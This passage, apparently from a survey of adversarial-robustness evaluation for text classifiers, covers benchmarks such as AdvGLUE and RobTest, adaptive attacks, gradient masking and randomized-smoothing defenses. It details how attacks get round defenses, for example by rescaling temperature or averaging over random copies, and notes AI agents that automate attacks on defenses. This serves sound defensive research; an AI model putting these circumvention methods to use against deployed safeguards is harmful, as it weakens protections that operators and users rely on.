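Finally, all three attacks are static. They search for new adversarial examples against each model, but nobody redesigned them to exploit a particular defense. When Li and colleagues saw that their attacks couldn't cope with the voting rule, they changed the defenses rather than the attacks. This makes the comparison fairer, but it leaves open how well the voting versions would withstand an attack designed for them.

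### AdvGLUE, a fixed set checked by people

A benchmark can avoid invalid texts by generating adversarial examples once, having people check them, and giving every model the same set. *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) did this for five tasks from GLUE, a widely used collection of language tests. Its benchmark, AdvGLUE, has 4,978 test examples from 14 kinds of attack, including word substitution, typos, paraphrase, distracting additions and examples that people wrote.

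Word-substitution and typo attacks first had to fool one of three models: BERT, RoBERTa, or a combination of several RoBERTa models. Wang and colleagues then filtered the examples in four stages. They kept only examples that also fooled the other two models and changed at most 15% of the words. Five people then labeled each remaining text. At least four of them had to agree on a label, and that label had to match the original.

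The table shows the share of all successful adversarial examples that each stage removed, averaged over five word-level attacks. The last column is calculated from the others. SST-2 consists of sentences from film reviews, QQP involves judging whether two questions mean the same thing, and the other three tasks involve judging how two pieces of text relate.

| Task | Didn't fool the other models | Changed too many words | People disagreed | People chose another label | Kept | Rejected by people, out of those they saw |
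|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 61.5% | 16.0% | 8.1% | 3.9% | 10.4% | 53% |
| QQP | 50.7% | 34.0% | 5.7% | 4.7% | 4.9% | 68% |
| MNLI | 41.4% | 39.4% | 8.6% | 5.0% | 5.6% | 71% |
| RTE | 56.0% | 21.4% | 7.1% | 5.9% | 9.5% | 58% |
| QNLI | 63.6% | 18.6% | 9.2% | 3.3% | 5.4% | 70% |

In Wang and colleagues' study, people rejected 53% to 71% of the adversarial examples they read. The paper's table doesn't support the abstract's claim that around 90% of adversarial examples change the meaning or mislead people, because automatic filters removed most of the examples before anyone read them. A text removed because it fooled BERT but not RoBERTa may still be valid.

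Even this range may not apply to ordinary attack output. The 15% limit removed the most heavily altered texts, which probably lowered the rejection rate, but the requirement to fool three models probably raised it. A substitution that really turns a positive review into a negative one will make all good classifiers change their answers, so the transfer filter tends to keep texts that people then have to reject. Some of the tasks are also hard without any attack. In a check on 100 unaltered examples per task, the majority of workers chose the wrong label for 5% of SST-2 examples and 15% of MNLI examples.

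Rejection rates varied widely by attack. On SST-2, people rejected 63% of the TextFooler examples they saw but 22% of those from TextBugger, which AdvGLUE uses only to make typos. About a third of the final test set skipped this review because Wang and colleagues treated the human-written examples and the distracting additions as already valid. The additions include random web addresses and strings such as "and true is true".

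Large models scored much lower on AdvGLUE than on GLUE. RoBERTa's average score fell from 91.4 to 50.2, and the best model, DeBERTa, fell from 92.7 to 60.9. The defenses helped little. FreeLB raised RoBERTa's score by 0.3 points, and SMART, a related training method, raised it by 3.5 points but lowered BERT's by 3.4. In TextDefender, FreeLB had raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler by 12.5 points. The models and tasks differ, so the results don't conflict, but they suggest a gain on one benchmark may not carry over to another.

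AdvGLUE scores differ from the usual accuracy under attack because the examples are fixed, and no attack searches for the tested model's own mistakes. BERT did worse than random guessing on every task, but the benchmark includes word-level examples only if they fooled another version of BERT. For any other model, the score mainly measures how far it shares the mistakes of BERT and RoBERTa. A model with different weaknesses could do well and still be easy to fool. Testing on a fixed set also can't show how many queries an attacker would need, or what happens when an attacker adapts to a defense.

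Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model could top the ranking just by making different errors. They reply that their examples expose weaknesses that many models share, and point to ELECTRA, which wasn't used to select the examples but scored 41.7, below RoBERTa. This shows that the examples are hard for other models too, but a model that passes them could still have other weaknesses, and a defense might well replace shared weaknesses with new ones.

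### RobTest, which grades the size of the change

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation*, object to filtering texts with a fixed similarity threshold. A sentence with "chancs" for "chances" and "takke" for "take" might fail such a check even though it keeps its meaning and resembles what real users type. Their toolkit, RobTest, instead measures robustness at several degrees of change and gives the smallest changes the most weight, on the assumption that smaller changes are more often valid.

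RobTest covers eight kinds of change, from typos and lookalike characters to synonyms, word endings and sentence structure. For word substitution, the degree is the share of words changed. If $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_n$ are the robustness scores from the highest degree to the lowest, the final score is $V_n$, where

$$V_1 = \theta_1, \qquad V_t = \beta V_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,\theta_t.$$

Chen and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.5. With five degrees (0.8, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.05), the lowest counts for half of the final score, the next for a quarter, and the two highest for a sixteenth each. They say that a smaller $\beta$ puts more emphasis on large changes, but in this formula it puts less emphasis on them.

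To test the assumption, three annotators judged the validity of 50 successful adversarial examples for each kind of change at each degree. A text was valid if it kept both its label and the part of the meaning that determines the label.

| Kind of change | Valid at 0.05 | Valid at 0.1 | Valid at 0.3 | Valid at 0.5 | Valid at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 44% | 32% | 20% | 14% | 14% |
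| Words proposed by a language model | 46% | 44% | 32% | 20% | 6% |
| Typos by an attacker | 96% | 94% | 26% | 6% | 2% |
| Distracting additions | 98% | 94% | 94% | 82% | 64% |
| Word endings | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98% | 98% |

Validity falls as the degree rises, and Chen and colleagues found that the degree predicted human judgments better than sentence similarity, grammar errors or fluency. But the degree predicts validity mainly within one kind of change. At a degree of 0.05, which means one new word in a 20-word sentence, only 44% of the synonym examples were valid. Weighting the validity rates in the same way as the scores gives 34% for synonyms and almost 100% for word endings. RobTest's synonym score therefore still depends mostly on invalid texts, while its score for word endings needs hardly any correction. Chen and colleagues suggest using the human ratings as weights, which would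 address this better.

RobTest also reports two scores at each degree. The usual worst-case score counts a text as lost if any altered version fools the model, and the average score is the share of altered versions that the model gets right. The average is useful at high degrees, where worst-case accuracy often drops to nearly zero and can no longer separate good models from bad ones. However, it is closer to a measure of how often ordinary variation causes errors than of whether a determined attacker will succeed.

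Which attacks are stronger also depends on which of the two scores is used. Attacks that used the model's probabilities to choose important words lowered the average score more than attacks that followed fixed rules, but the rule-based attacks lowered the worst-case score more. This is probably because the probability-based attacks tried changes to only a few words and missed adversarial examples elsewhere.

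Chen and colleagues demonstrated RobTest on two sizes of RoBERTa, and the larger one was more robust to every kind of change. They left defenses to later work, so they don't offer an alternative to TextDefender's ranking.

### Settings in recent papers

Two recent papers show how much evaluations still vary. In *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) present a defense that removes the dominant direction from a model's internal vectors for the words of a text, in the hope of leaving fewer weak spots to exploit. They tested it on eight datasets covering sentiment, subjectivity, paraphrase, entailment and commonsense reasoning. This is a broader range of tasks than TextDefender's, but it doesn't include sorting news by topic, so the results can't be compared with the AG News half of TextDefender's.

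In *Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models*, Alajmi, Salman and Ahmad (2026) moved further from the English benchmarks by running six attacks designed for Arabic on five models that classify the sentiment of tweets. Three of the attacks alter characters, two replace words and one paraphrases the text. Adding diacritics, the marks that show vowels in Arabic, cut some models' accuracy by 92%, and changing conjunctions cut it by up to 58%. They report largely the same measures as the English benchmarks, namely accuracy, attack success rate, the amount of change and similarity in meaning.

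They had good reason to design their own attacks. English has no close equivalent of Arabic diacritics, which can change a word's meaning completely, so TextDefender's limits on word substitution could not be used to judge whether such a change is valid. A common standard for several languages could use the same measures and the same procedure for checking validity with readers, but each language would need its own attacks and thresholds.

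## What makes an attack adaptive

TextDefender runs the same three attacks against every defense. An attacker who knows which defense is in place can instead design an attack to get around it, and a defense that does well against the standard attacks may fail against a tailored one.

A static attack, such as TextFooler, applies the same procedure to every defense. A transferred attack tests one model with adversarial examples found on another, as AdvGLUE does with examples that fooled BERT and RoBERTa. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the particular defense it targets.

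Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, add that an adaptive attack must be designed after the defense is completely specified, and that only the threat model may limit the attacker. A threat model states the conditions under which a defense is supposed to be secure: what the attacker wants, knows and may change. Adaptive attacks must therefore obey the same constraints as any other attack. If developers claim robustness only to synonym substitution, breaking their defense with typos is informative but doesn't refute the claim.

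Some papers use "adaptive" differently. *From Insight to Exploit* (Sultana, Rashid et al., 2025) applies it to an attack that uses language models to determine how to reword each text. This attack adjusts to the input and the target model, but not to a defense. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang et al., 2026), a paper on attacks against AI agents, separates "defense-adaptive" attackers, who know the defense, from "iterative-adaptive" ones, who keep querying the target and revising their attempts. TextFooler is iterative-adaptive but not defense-adaptive.

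### From surviving an attack to being robust

Suppose an attack $A$ fails on an input $x$. The researcher has observed that $f(A(x)) = y$, but robustness means that $f(x') = y$ for every allowed text $x'$ in $S(x)$. To get from one to the other, the researcher has to assume that $A$ would have found an adversarial example if $S(x)$ contained one. That assumption rests on three premises:

1. $A$ searches the allowed changes well.
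2. $A$ didn't fail because the defense hid the signal it follows.
3. $A$'s objective covers the whole defended system.

A poor search can miss adversarial examples even when the model has no defense. Against ordinary BERT, for example, beam search sometimes succeeded far more often than TextFooler's search. A defense can also work better against one search than others, especially if its developers trained on that attack's output. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier on typos from an attack called DeepWordBug. Its accuracy rose from 20.1% to 37.4% under DeepWordBug, but only from 17.8% to 22.4% under TextFooler.

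An attack's objective can fail by leaving out part of the system. For example, a defense might correct spelling before it classifies the text. An attack on the classifier alone might settle on "perfcet", which the corrector would turn back into "perfect", so the attack would fail. An attack that ran every candidate through the corrector would reject "perfcet" and might find a synonym that works. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-tested 13 defenses, most of them for image classifiers, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, and listed attacking the full defense among the lessons from seven of them.

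They also found attacks that could fail even with a perfect search, because the objective was a poor measure of success. This can happen with text when there are more than two classes. Suppose one altered news item gets a probability of 0.40 for the correct class and 0.20 for each of the other three, while another gets 0.45 for the correct class and 0.55 for sports. An attack that only minimizes the correct class's probability selects the first text, but only the second is misclassified. TextFooler avoids this mistake by checking for flipped labels first, although it can still choose poorly at earlier steps.

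### Gradient masking

An attack needs a signal that shows whether a change to the input has helped. Most attacks on images follow the gradient, while attacks such as TextFooler follow changes in the model's probabilities. Gradient masking occurs when a defense hides this signal. The model still gets the same inputs wrong, but they are harder to find.

For example, a toy classifier calls a review positive if the review's score is above 0.5. The attack is allowed to replace "perfect" with "flawless" and "actor" with "thespian". It goes through the words in order and keeps a substitute only if it lowers the score.

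| Text | Exact score | Rounded score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect performance by the actor | 0.98 | 1 | positive |
| Flawless performance by the actor | 0.70 | 1 | positive |
| Perfect performance by the thespian | 0.90 | 1 | positive |
| Flawless performance by the thespian | 0.40 | 0 | negative |

With exact scores, the attack keeps "flawless" because it lowers the score to 0.70. "Thespian" then lowers it to 0.40 and flips the label. With rounded scores, "flawless" doesn't change the score, so the attack puts "perfect" back. "Thespian" on its own doesn't change the score either, and the attack stops. The model appears robust on this review, even though rounding doesn't change its label for any of the four texts. Trying all four texts would expose the error, and so would a decision-based attack that starts by replacing both words.

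Raina and colleagues produced the same effect in a real classifier, DeBERTa, on short film reviews. A classifier computes a raw score $l_c$ for each class $c$ and turns the scores into probabilities. They divided the raw scores by a number $T$, called the temperature:

$$P(c \mid x; T) = \frac{\exp(l_c/T)}{\sum_i \exp(l_i/T)}$$

A low temperature makes the model extremely confident without changing any of its labels. For example, if the correct class leads by 2, its probability is 88% at $T = 1$, and a substitution that cuts the lead to 1 lowers the probability to 73%. At $T = 0.01$, both probabilities are so close to 1 that a computer normally stores them as exactly 1.

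An attacker can undo this by choosing a temperature that makes the model's confidence match its accuracy on some labeled texts. The attacker then runs the attack on the rescaled model and submits the resulting texts to the original one. The table shows accuracy under attack.

| Attack | Original model | Overconfident model | Overconfident model, attacker rescales |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 31.4% | 37.7% | 31.4% |
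| TextFooler | 17.8% | 54.4% | 17.8% |
| PWWS | 20.4% | 59.3% | 20.5% |
| DeepWordBug | 20.1% | 65.6% | 21.6% |

Raina and colleagues attribute the apparent gain to a noisy signal. For TextFooler, the cause is probably just rounding. With two classes, temperature doesn't affect which of two texts has the lower probability for the correct class, so TextFooler would make the same choices at any temperature if the arithmetic were exact. BAE may be affected less because its substitutes often reverse the sentiment, and an attack can find a single word that flips the label without guidance.

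Masking can also happen by accident. When Raina and colleagues normalized the gradients during otherwise ordinary training, the model became overconfident, and its accuracy under TextFooler rose to 47.2%. Rescaling brought it back down to 18.8%. They recommend checking every robustness evaluation with rescaling. This requires the raw scores, so an attacker who sees only rounded probabilities would need another method.

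### The record in image classification

Researchers learned to distrust static attacks after a long run of image defenses failed. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses from ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference, whose developers claimed robustness even against attackers with full access to the model. Seven relied on masked gradients. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partly, all within the threat models the developers had chosen.

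Some of the seven used operations that have no useful gradient, some used randomness, and some chained so many computations that the gradient vanished or exploded. Athalye and colleagues found ways around each. For a defense that cleans an image with a function $g$ before passing it to the classifier $f$, the cleaned image is close to the original, so they treated $g$ as if it did nothing when computing the gradient:

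$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_z f(z)\,\big|_{z = g(x)}$$

The attack still ran $g$ on every image but no longer needed its gradient. Athalye and colleagues used this method to cut the accuracy of a defense called PixelDefend from a claimed 46% to 9%. The two defenses that didn't mask gradients were both forms of adversarial training, and the team could not refute the claims made for either.

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) advise developers to assume that the attacker knows how the defense works, and to try as hard as they can to break it themselves. Developers may keep some things secret, such as new random numbers generated for each input, but not the algorithm.

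By 2020, nearly all new defenses came with an adaptive evaluation, up from almost none in 2017. Tramèr and colleagues still circumvented all 13 defenses they tested, and most were no more robust than an undefended model. Many developers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defense without adapting it to their own. The successful attacks needed no new techniques and were simpler than the ones the developers had tried. Tramèr and colleagues chose the 13 defenses from three leading conferences to cover a variety of ideas, so they are not a random sample. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count more than thirty published defenses that later work showed to be ineffective.

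The pattern has continued with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found that none of twelve published defenses held against adaptive attackers.

Research on text classifiers varies in how adaptive its attacks are. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) compares defenses using GeneticAttack, PWWS, particle swarm search and TextFooler, all at least five years old. *SemRoDe* (2024) discusses how an attacker who understood its defense might defeat it, and tests character and punctuation insertions taken from earlier attacks. This is a step toward adaptive evaluation, but it mostly widens the range of changes instead of searching harder among the word substitutions the defense was designed to resist.

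### Sanity tests for text attacks

Several simple tests from work on images can reveal that an attack is failing for a reason other than the model's robustness. Each needs some adjustment for text.

**More freedom must not reduce success.** If a larger substitution set contains everything in a smaller one, so that $S(x) \subseteq S'(x)$, then

$$\min_{x' \in S'(x)} \mathbf{1}[f(x') = y] \;\le\; \min_{x' \in S(x)} \mathbf{1}[f(x') = y].$$

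When an attack can choose from more substitutes, true robust accuracy can only fall or stay the same. If the measured accuracy rises by more than chance would explain, the attack has a problem. In text, the problem may be greedy search, since an extra substitute can look best at first but lead the search away from a successful attack. Counting a text as successfully attacked if the run with or without the extra substitutes succeeds removes this effect.

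A larger query budget shouldn't lower an attack's success rate, and at some point doubling the budget should barely raise it. TextFooler fails on most short reviews with 50 queries but succeeds on most with 150, so a test that stopped at 50 would mostly measure the effect of the query limit.

**Having less information about the model should not make an attack more successful.** A decision-based attack shouldn't beat a score-based one, and neither transferred examples nor random substitutions should fool a model where a direct attack fails. In its original evaluation, one ICLR 2018 defense had 80% accuracy under an attack with full access to the model but only 67% on transferred examples, which suggested that the full-access attack was too weak.

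For text, this comparison requires equal constraints and large enough budgets. The decision-based attack by Maheshwary and colleagues beat TextFooler under looser constraints, so the result was not a sign of masking. Gradient attacks are also less reliable on text because words are discrete, so if one does worse than TextFooler, that is weaker evidence of masking than it would be for images. Raina and colleagues found that transferred examples exposed some of an overconfident model's errors, but fewer than rescaling did.

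**An unlimited attack should succeed almost always.** If any word may replace any other, even a perfect classifier has a robust accuracy near zero. To run this test, researchers need to remove the similarity and grammar checks and the limit on changed words, and let the attack choose from the whole vocabulary instead of, for example, 50 neighbors per word. If the attack still fails often, the search or the code probably has a fault. The exception is a model that gives nearly everything the same label, which its clean accuracy would reveal. Researchers can't use the resulting texts to measure robustness, because their correct labels have changed.

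An attack can pass all these tests and still be weak. Carlini and colleagues warn that some completely ineffective defenses probably satisfy every item on their checklist.

### Whether adaptive attacks ask too much

Adaptive attacks take a lot of work. Carlini and colleagues report that re-implementing the defenses for the 2018 study took five times as long as attacking them, and estimate that only one paper re-evaluates old defenses for every ten that propose new ones. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) argues that the computing costs of language models will discourage outsiders even more. Developers of a defense therefore have good reason to run adaptive attacks themselves, since they already have running code and know the defense best. Computing costs are a weaker excuse for skipping these attacks on classifiers the size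 of BERT, which need little computing power.

Adaptive attacks are also getting easier to automate. Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that they cannot be automated, but in the conference version of *AutoAdvExBench*, AI agents broke 37% of real image defenses and 87% of simplified ones written as exercises. *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents designed attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing ones.

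Another objection is that results aren't comparable when every defense faces its own attack. If one defense scores 40% and another 30%, the second may just have faced a more skillful attacker. Static benchmarks avoid this problem, but the same test isn't equally hard for every defense. It makes more sense to standardize the constraints, the test texts and the target model, and let the attacks differ. Some work also tries to standardize the attacker's side. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) describes AttackBench, a protocol for finding the strongest implementations of attacks. *AutoDojo* (2026) offers a repeatable adaptive test for AI agents that needs few resources, and some of the ten defenses tested still provided protection.

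The objection that adaptive evaluation never ends is harder to answer, because no number of failed attacks proves a model robust and critics can always tell its developers to try harder. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that the problem is worse for general-purpose language models, where researchers can't easily define a successful attack or decide which inputs to allow. Text classifiers have a clear measure of error once researchers agree on the allowed changes.

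Still, failed attacks are evidence of robustness, and the evidence is stronger when the attacker understood the defense and had a real chance of breaking it. Defenses can meet this demand, as the two adversarially trained models from 2018 show. Developers can describe the attacks they tried and why they think each one failed, which gives the next attacker somewhere to start. If they can certify a model for a fixed substitution set, they can stop searching for attacks within that set, because the proof also covers the ones nobody has thought of yet.

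## Defenses that use randomness

Interval bounds can certify small classifiers, but they become too loose to be useful with BERT. Randomized smoothing avoids this problem because it needs only the model's answers, whatever its internal structure. It makes many randomly altered copies of a text, classifies each one and combines the results. If $f$ is an ordinary classifier and $Z$ is a random copy of the text $x$, the smoothed classifier gives the label that $f$ returns most often:

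$$g(x) = \arg\max_{c}\ P\big(f(Z) = c\big)$$

Randomized defenses are based on the idea that an adversarial example depends on a few carefully chosen words, so random changes will often undo its effect. But randomness can raise accuracy under attack just by hiding the signal that guides the attack.

An early defense, from *Defense of Word-level Adversarial Attacks via Random Substitution Encoding* (Wang and Wang, 2020), classifies a single randomized copy of each text. It replaces words with randomly chosen synonyms during both training and testing. Under the PWWS attack, a recurrent network's accuracy on IMDB rose from 26.3% to 82.2%, while its clean accuracy fell by less than two points. The defense draws new synonyms for every query, so when PWWS compares two candidates, part of the difference in their scores is due to chance. The higher accuracy under attack could therefore mean that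 the model makes fewer mistakes or only that PWWS finds fewer of them.

### SAFER and the vote margin

SAFER, the defense by Ye and colleagues, works in four steps:

1. List the synonyms that an attacker may use for each word.
2. Give each word a larger replacement set, made up of the closest words that a chain of synonyms connects to it, up to a limit of 100.
3. Make many copies of the text, replacing every word with a random member of its replacement set, and classify each copy.
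4. Return the label with the most votes.

The classifier also trains on texts with random replacements, since it would otherwise do poorly on such odd inputs.

The certificate relies on the overlap between replacement sets. Suppose an attacker changes "perfect" to "flawless", and the two words' sets have 95 of their 100 members in common. Then 95% of the random draws could equally have come from the original word, so the change can shift each label's share of the votes by at most five percentage points. For several changed words, the overlaps multiply. If $q$ is one minus their product, the label can't change as long as

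$$p_{\text{first}} - p_{\text{second}} > 2q,$$

where $p_{\text{first}}$ and $p_{\text{second}}$ are the vote shares of the two leading labels on the original text. The factor of 2 is there because the first label may lose votes while the second gains them.

For example, suppose a review gets 70% positive votes and 30% negative ones, and the attacker can change two words with overlaps of 95% and 90%. The product of the overlaps is 0.855, so $q$ is 14.5%. In the worst case, the vote shifts to 55.5% positive and 44.5% negative, and the review is still classified as positive. If the attacker can change a third word with an overlap of 90%, $q$ rises to 23%, and the worst case becomes 47% positive and 53% negative. SAFER then can't certify the review, although there may be no substitution that flips its label.

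SAFER can sometimes certify a text even if an attacker replaces every word. If a chain of synonyms contains no more than 100 words, they all have the same replacement set, so swapping one for another doesn't change the vote. Larger sets therefore help up to a point. When Ye and colleagues raised the limit from 20 words to 100, a convolutional network's certified accuracy on IMDB rose from 65.58% to 81.16%, while its clean accuracy fell by only 0.4 points. Certified accuracy was much lower on Amazon reviews, at 24.92%, but still higher than the 14.00% achieved with interval bounds.

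### RanMASK and hidden words

RanMASK, a defense by Zeng and colleagues, needs no synonym list. It replaces a fixed share of the words with the placeholder that BERT learned to fill in during pretraining. In their example, an attacker has changed "I really like the movie" to "I truly like this movie", and RanMASK leaves three of the five words visible in each masked copy of the sentence.

| Copy | Label |
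|---|---|
| I ___ like ___ movie | positive |
| I truly ___ this ___ | negative |
| ___ truly like ___ movie | positive |
| I ___ ___ this movie | neutral |
| ___ truly like this ___ | positive |

Positive wins with three votes out of five.

A changed word can affect only the copies in which it is visible. If a text has $h$ words, $k$ of them stay visible and the attacker changes $d$, the share of copies that show at least one changed word is

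$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{h-d}{k} \Big/ \binom{h}{k}.$$

If 90% of the words in a 40-word news item are hidden, each masked copy shows four words. One changed word appears in 10% of the copies, and at least one of five changed words appears in 42.7%. If all of the copies in that 42.7% switched from the right label to the same wrong one, the right label would need more than 92.7% of the original vote to keep its majority. This threshold applies to any change to the five words, including typos.

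Zeng and colleagues use a less demanding condition. A copy that was already wrong can't switch away from the right label, so they multiply $\Delta$ by $\beta$, the share of the affected copies that were originally right. In their experiments, $\beta$ was almost equal to the overall vote share when they chose the changed positions at random, so they use the overall share instead. In the example, this lowers the required vote from 92.7% to 87.3%.

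This shortcut weakens the guarantee because attackers look for words such as "perfect" rather than choosing positions at random, and the classifier is probably right more often than average on copies that show these words. Suppose the right label wins 88% of all copies but 95% of those that show a targeted word. In the worst case, the attack leaves it with 47% of the vote, yet the shortcut would still certify the text. A strict certificate would need an upper bound on $\beta$ for every choice of positions, or would have to set $\beta$ to 1.

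Hiding more words certifies texts against more changed words but lowers clean accuracy. On AG News, hiding 40% of the words gave 96.2% clean accuracy and certified at least half of the texts against one changed word. Hiding 90% gave 91.1% and certified half of them against five. Accuracy falls more in sentiment classification. On SST-2, certifying half the sentences against two changed words required hiding 70% of the words, which gave 83.3% clean accuracy, about nine points lower than with 30% hidden. With 90% hidden, accuracy fell to 49.6%, no better than guessing, because most masked copies no longer contained the words that express the sentiment. *RobustMask* (2025) applies the same masking idea to models that rank search results.

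### Voting and averaging

SAFER and RanMASK can either count the copies' labels or average the classifier's raw scores for each class. Li and colleagues tested both options with TextFooler on AG News.

| Defense | Clean accuracy | Under attack, averaging | Under attack, voting | Gain from voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (BERT) | 94.5% | 19.1% | – | – |
| SAFER | 94.3% | 31.8% | 78.6% | 46.8 points |
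| RanMASK, 5% hidden | 94.5% | 21.5% | 68.6% | 47.1 points |
| RanMASK, 90% hidden | 91.7% | 37.9% | 47.9% | 10.0 points |

(They also report gains from voting under TextBugger, but some of those figures match their BERT-Attack results elsewhere in the paper, so that column may be mislabeled.)

Switching from averaging to voting reverses the ranking of the three defenses, with RanMASK at 90% of words hidden going from best to worst. With 5% hidden, RanMASK barely improves on undefended BERT with averaging but seems to be a strong defense with voting.

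The reason is that hiding 5% of a 44-word news item removes about two words, so the copies are nearly identical and usually get the same label. Suppose a substitution lowers the average probability of the right class from 97% to 80%, but every copy still gets the right label. An attack can detect that drop if it has access to the average, but the vote count is 100 to 0 both before and after the substitution. With only the votes, TextFooler can't identify which words matter, and it leaves a word unchanged when no substitute lowers the score. This is a form of gradient masking, much like rounding the scores. With 90% of the words hidden, the copies differ far more and the vote is often split, so it still gives the attack some guidance, which fits the much smaller gain from voting at that rate.

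Li and colleagues believe voting is useful in practice, but they recommend averaging in evaluations because the literature lacks effective attacks on voting defenses.

The choice between voting and averaging also affects RanMASK's own published results. Under BERT-Attack on AG News, Zeng and colleagues report 41.1% accuracy with voting, higher than any other defense they tested. With averaging, accuracy falls to 30.0%, slightly above the undefended model's 26.7% but well below the 39.1% for data augmentation. Under TextFooler, RanMASK outperforms the other defenses with both voting (55.1%) and averaging (42.7%), so its advantage there doesn't depend on hidden scores.

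### RSMI

*Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (Moon, Joty and colleagues, 2023) introduces RSMI, a defense that adds random noise to the model's internal vectors and hides words that most influence its prediction, since an attacker has probably changed some of them. RSMI first takes a vote among a few noisy predictions. If there is no clear winner, it tries 50 more copies of the text, choosing at random which of the influential words to hide.

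For their main tests, Moon and colleagues replaced this second vote with an average to avoid misleading the attacks. RSMI raised BERT's accuracy on IMDB under TextFooler from 5.9% to 56.4%, or to 34.9% if it added noise but hid no words at test time. Using the vote instead of the average added another 20.8 points, and this gain ranged from 8.5 to 22.4 points across two models and three datasets.

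Moon and colleagues also tested a model that hides words at random, without the added noise. When the model hid two words, the attack succeeded 76.6% of the time against a single copy and 96.3% of the time against an average of 50 copies. Averaging mostly helped the attack by making the scores steadier, although it should make a smoothed classifier's predictions more reliable. They conclude that random hiding appeared robust largely because it obscured the signal the attack uses.

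### A random step that the attack never saw

Hauser and colleagues report much lower success rates, below 5% for every attack they tested. Their defense trains BERT on texts in which random neighbors replace important words. At test time, it makes eight copies of each text, replaces 40% of the words in each copy (not counting stop words) with random neighbors, and adds up the classifier's raw scores across the copies.

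| Model | Clean accuracy, AG News | TextFooler success, AG News | Clean accuracy, Yelp | TextFooler success, Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 94.6% | 85.0% | 97.3% | 90.5% |
| With extra training | 94.8% | 52.4% | 97.1% | 29.8% |
| With extra training and random step | 93.8% | 3.9% | 96.6% | 4.4% |
| With random step only | 87.9% | 10.3% | 94.5% | 6.1% |

For the last two rows, TextFooler attacked the classifier without the random step, and Hauser and colleagues then checked how many of its adversarial examples still worked once they added the step. They concede that a real attacker would attack the whole system, and they leave that test to future work. They expect the defense to remain hard to break because the attacker's search would be less reliable.

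The low success rates are weak evidence for that claim, though it may be true. TextFooler stops as soon as the predicted label changes, so many of its adversarial examples are probably only just misclassified, and almost any disturbance can change the label back. Hiding a random 5% of the words undid 63% of attacks on AG News. Even BERT with no robustness training seems to resist about 90% of attacks once the random step is added. An attacker who knew about the step could keep changing words until most of the random copies were misclassified.

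Results for SAFER give a rough idea of how Hauser and colleagues' defense might perform against an attack on the whole system. SAFER also averages over random substitutions, and Li and colleagues attacked it with the random step in place. TextFooler succeeded on 50.3% of AG News texts even when SAFER used the attacker's own synonym source. The two defenses train differently and the attacks had different limits, so this doesn't predict the success rate against Hauser and colleagues' whole system, but it shows that the rate could be far from 3.9%.

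The number of copies also has opposite effects in the two kinds of test. In Hauser and colleagues' test, increasing the copies from 4 to 32 raised the share of TextFooler attacks undone on AG News from 92.1% to 93.0%. In Moon and colleagues' test of random hiding, where the attack faced the random step, more copies made the attack more successful.

### Adaptive tests of random defenses

An adaptive attack can average over the randomness by submitting each candidate many times. If a text's score varies with a standard deviation of 0.10 between queries, and a good substitution lowers the true score by 0.02, the attacker would need about 200 queries for each version of the text, with and without the substitution, to reduce the standard error of the difference to 0.01. TextDefender's query cap allows 2,200 queries for a 44-word text, which is enough to score only 11 versions of it this precisely.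 But an attacker who has a copy of the model can run these queries privately, and can also average the raw scores that a voting defense hides.

The other option is a decision-based attack. Unanimous votes don't hinder it, because it never needed the scores.

Tests of this kind on text defenses are hard to find. The results above with averaged scores, where SAFER's accuracy under TextFooler fell from 78.6% to 31.8%, come closest to the first option. For the second, Wang and Wang ran a crude attack that swaps random synonyms until the model predicts the wrong label. Their defended recurrent network kept 83.1% accuracy on IMDB, but the undefended one kept 80.6%, so the attack was too weak to reveal much. Hoang and Doan report that RanMASK's accuracy on AG News fell to 19.8% under MAYA, an attack that can rewrite phrases and sentences as well as words. MAYA wasn't designed to defeat RanMASK,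 so an adaptive attack might lower its accuracy further.

Tests of text defenses can borrow methods from work on other kinds of input. *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* (2021) tests its own defense with an attack that averages the gradient over 16 random passes. *RS-Del* (2023) explains how to build a differentiable approximation of a smoothed sequence classifier that gradient attacks can use.

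An adaptive test also has to define success, since a random defense may give the same text different labels. Moon and colleagues ran RSMI 1,000 times on adversarial examples that had fooled it, and found that it classified most of them correctly in a typical run. Counting these examples as successful attacks makes sense if the attacker can resubmit a text until it fools the defense. If the attacker has only one try, it is better to measure how often the text fools the defense in new runs, and an ordinary evaluation may understate robustness by that measure.

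### What a smoothing certificate covers

If the vote margin is large enough, no attack can change the majority label using a text in the certified set. The proofs for SAFER and RanMASK apply to their voting versions, so within that set, voting can guarantee robustness as well as hide a signal from the attacker.

The guarantee is statistical, because nobody can classify every possible copy. Zeng and colleagues certify each text with 5,000 copies at 95% confidence, but use only 100 when they test RanMASK against attacks. With so few copies, a close vote can give the wrong label by chance even if the majority over all possible copies is right.

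Many attacks also make changes outside the certified set, such as swapping in a synonym that is missing from SAFER's list. RanMASK's certificate allows any replacement word but covers changes to only a few words in each text. With 90% of the words hidden, RanMASK certifies half of AG News texts against changes to about 11% of their words, while TextFooler changes about 23% on average.

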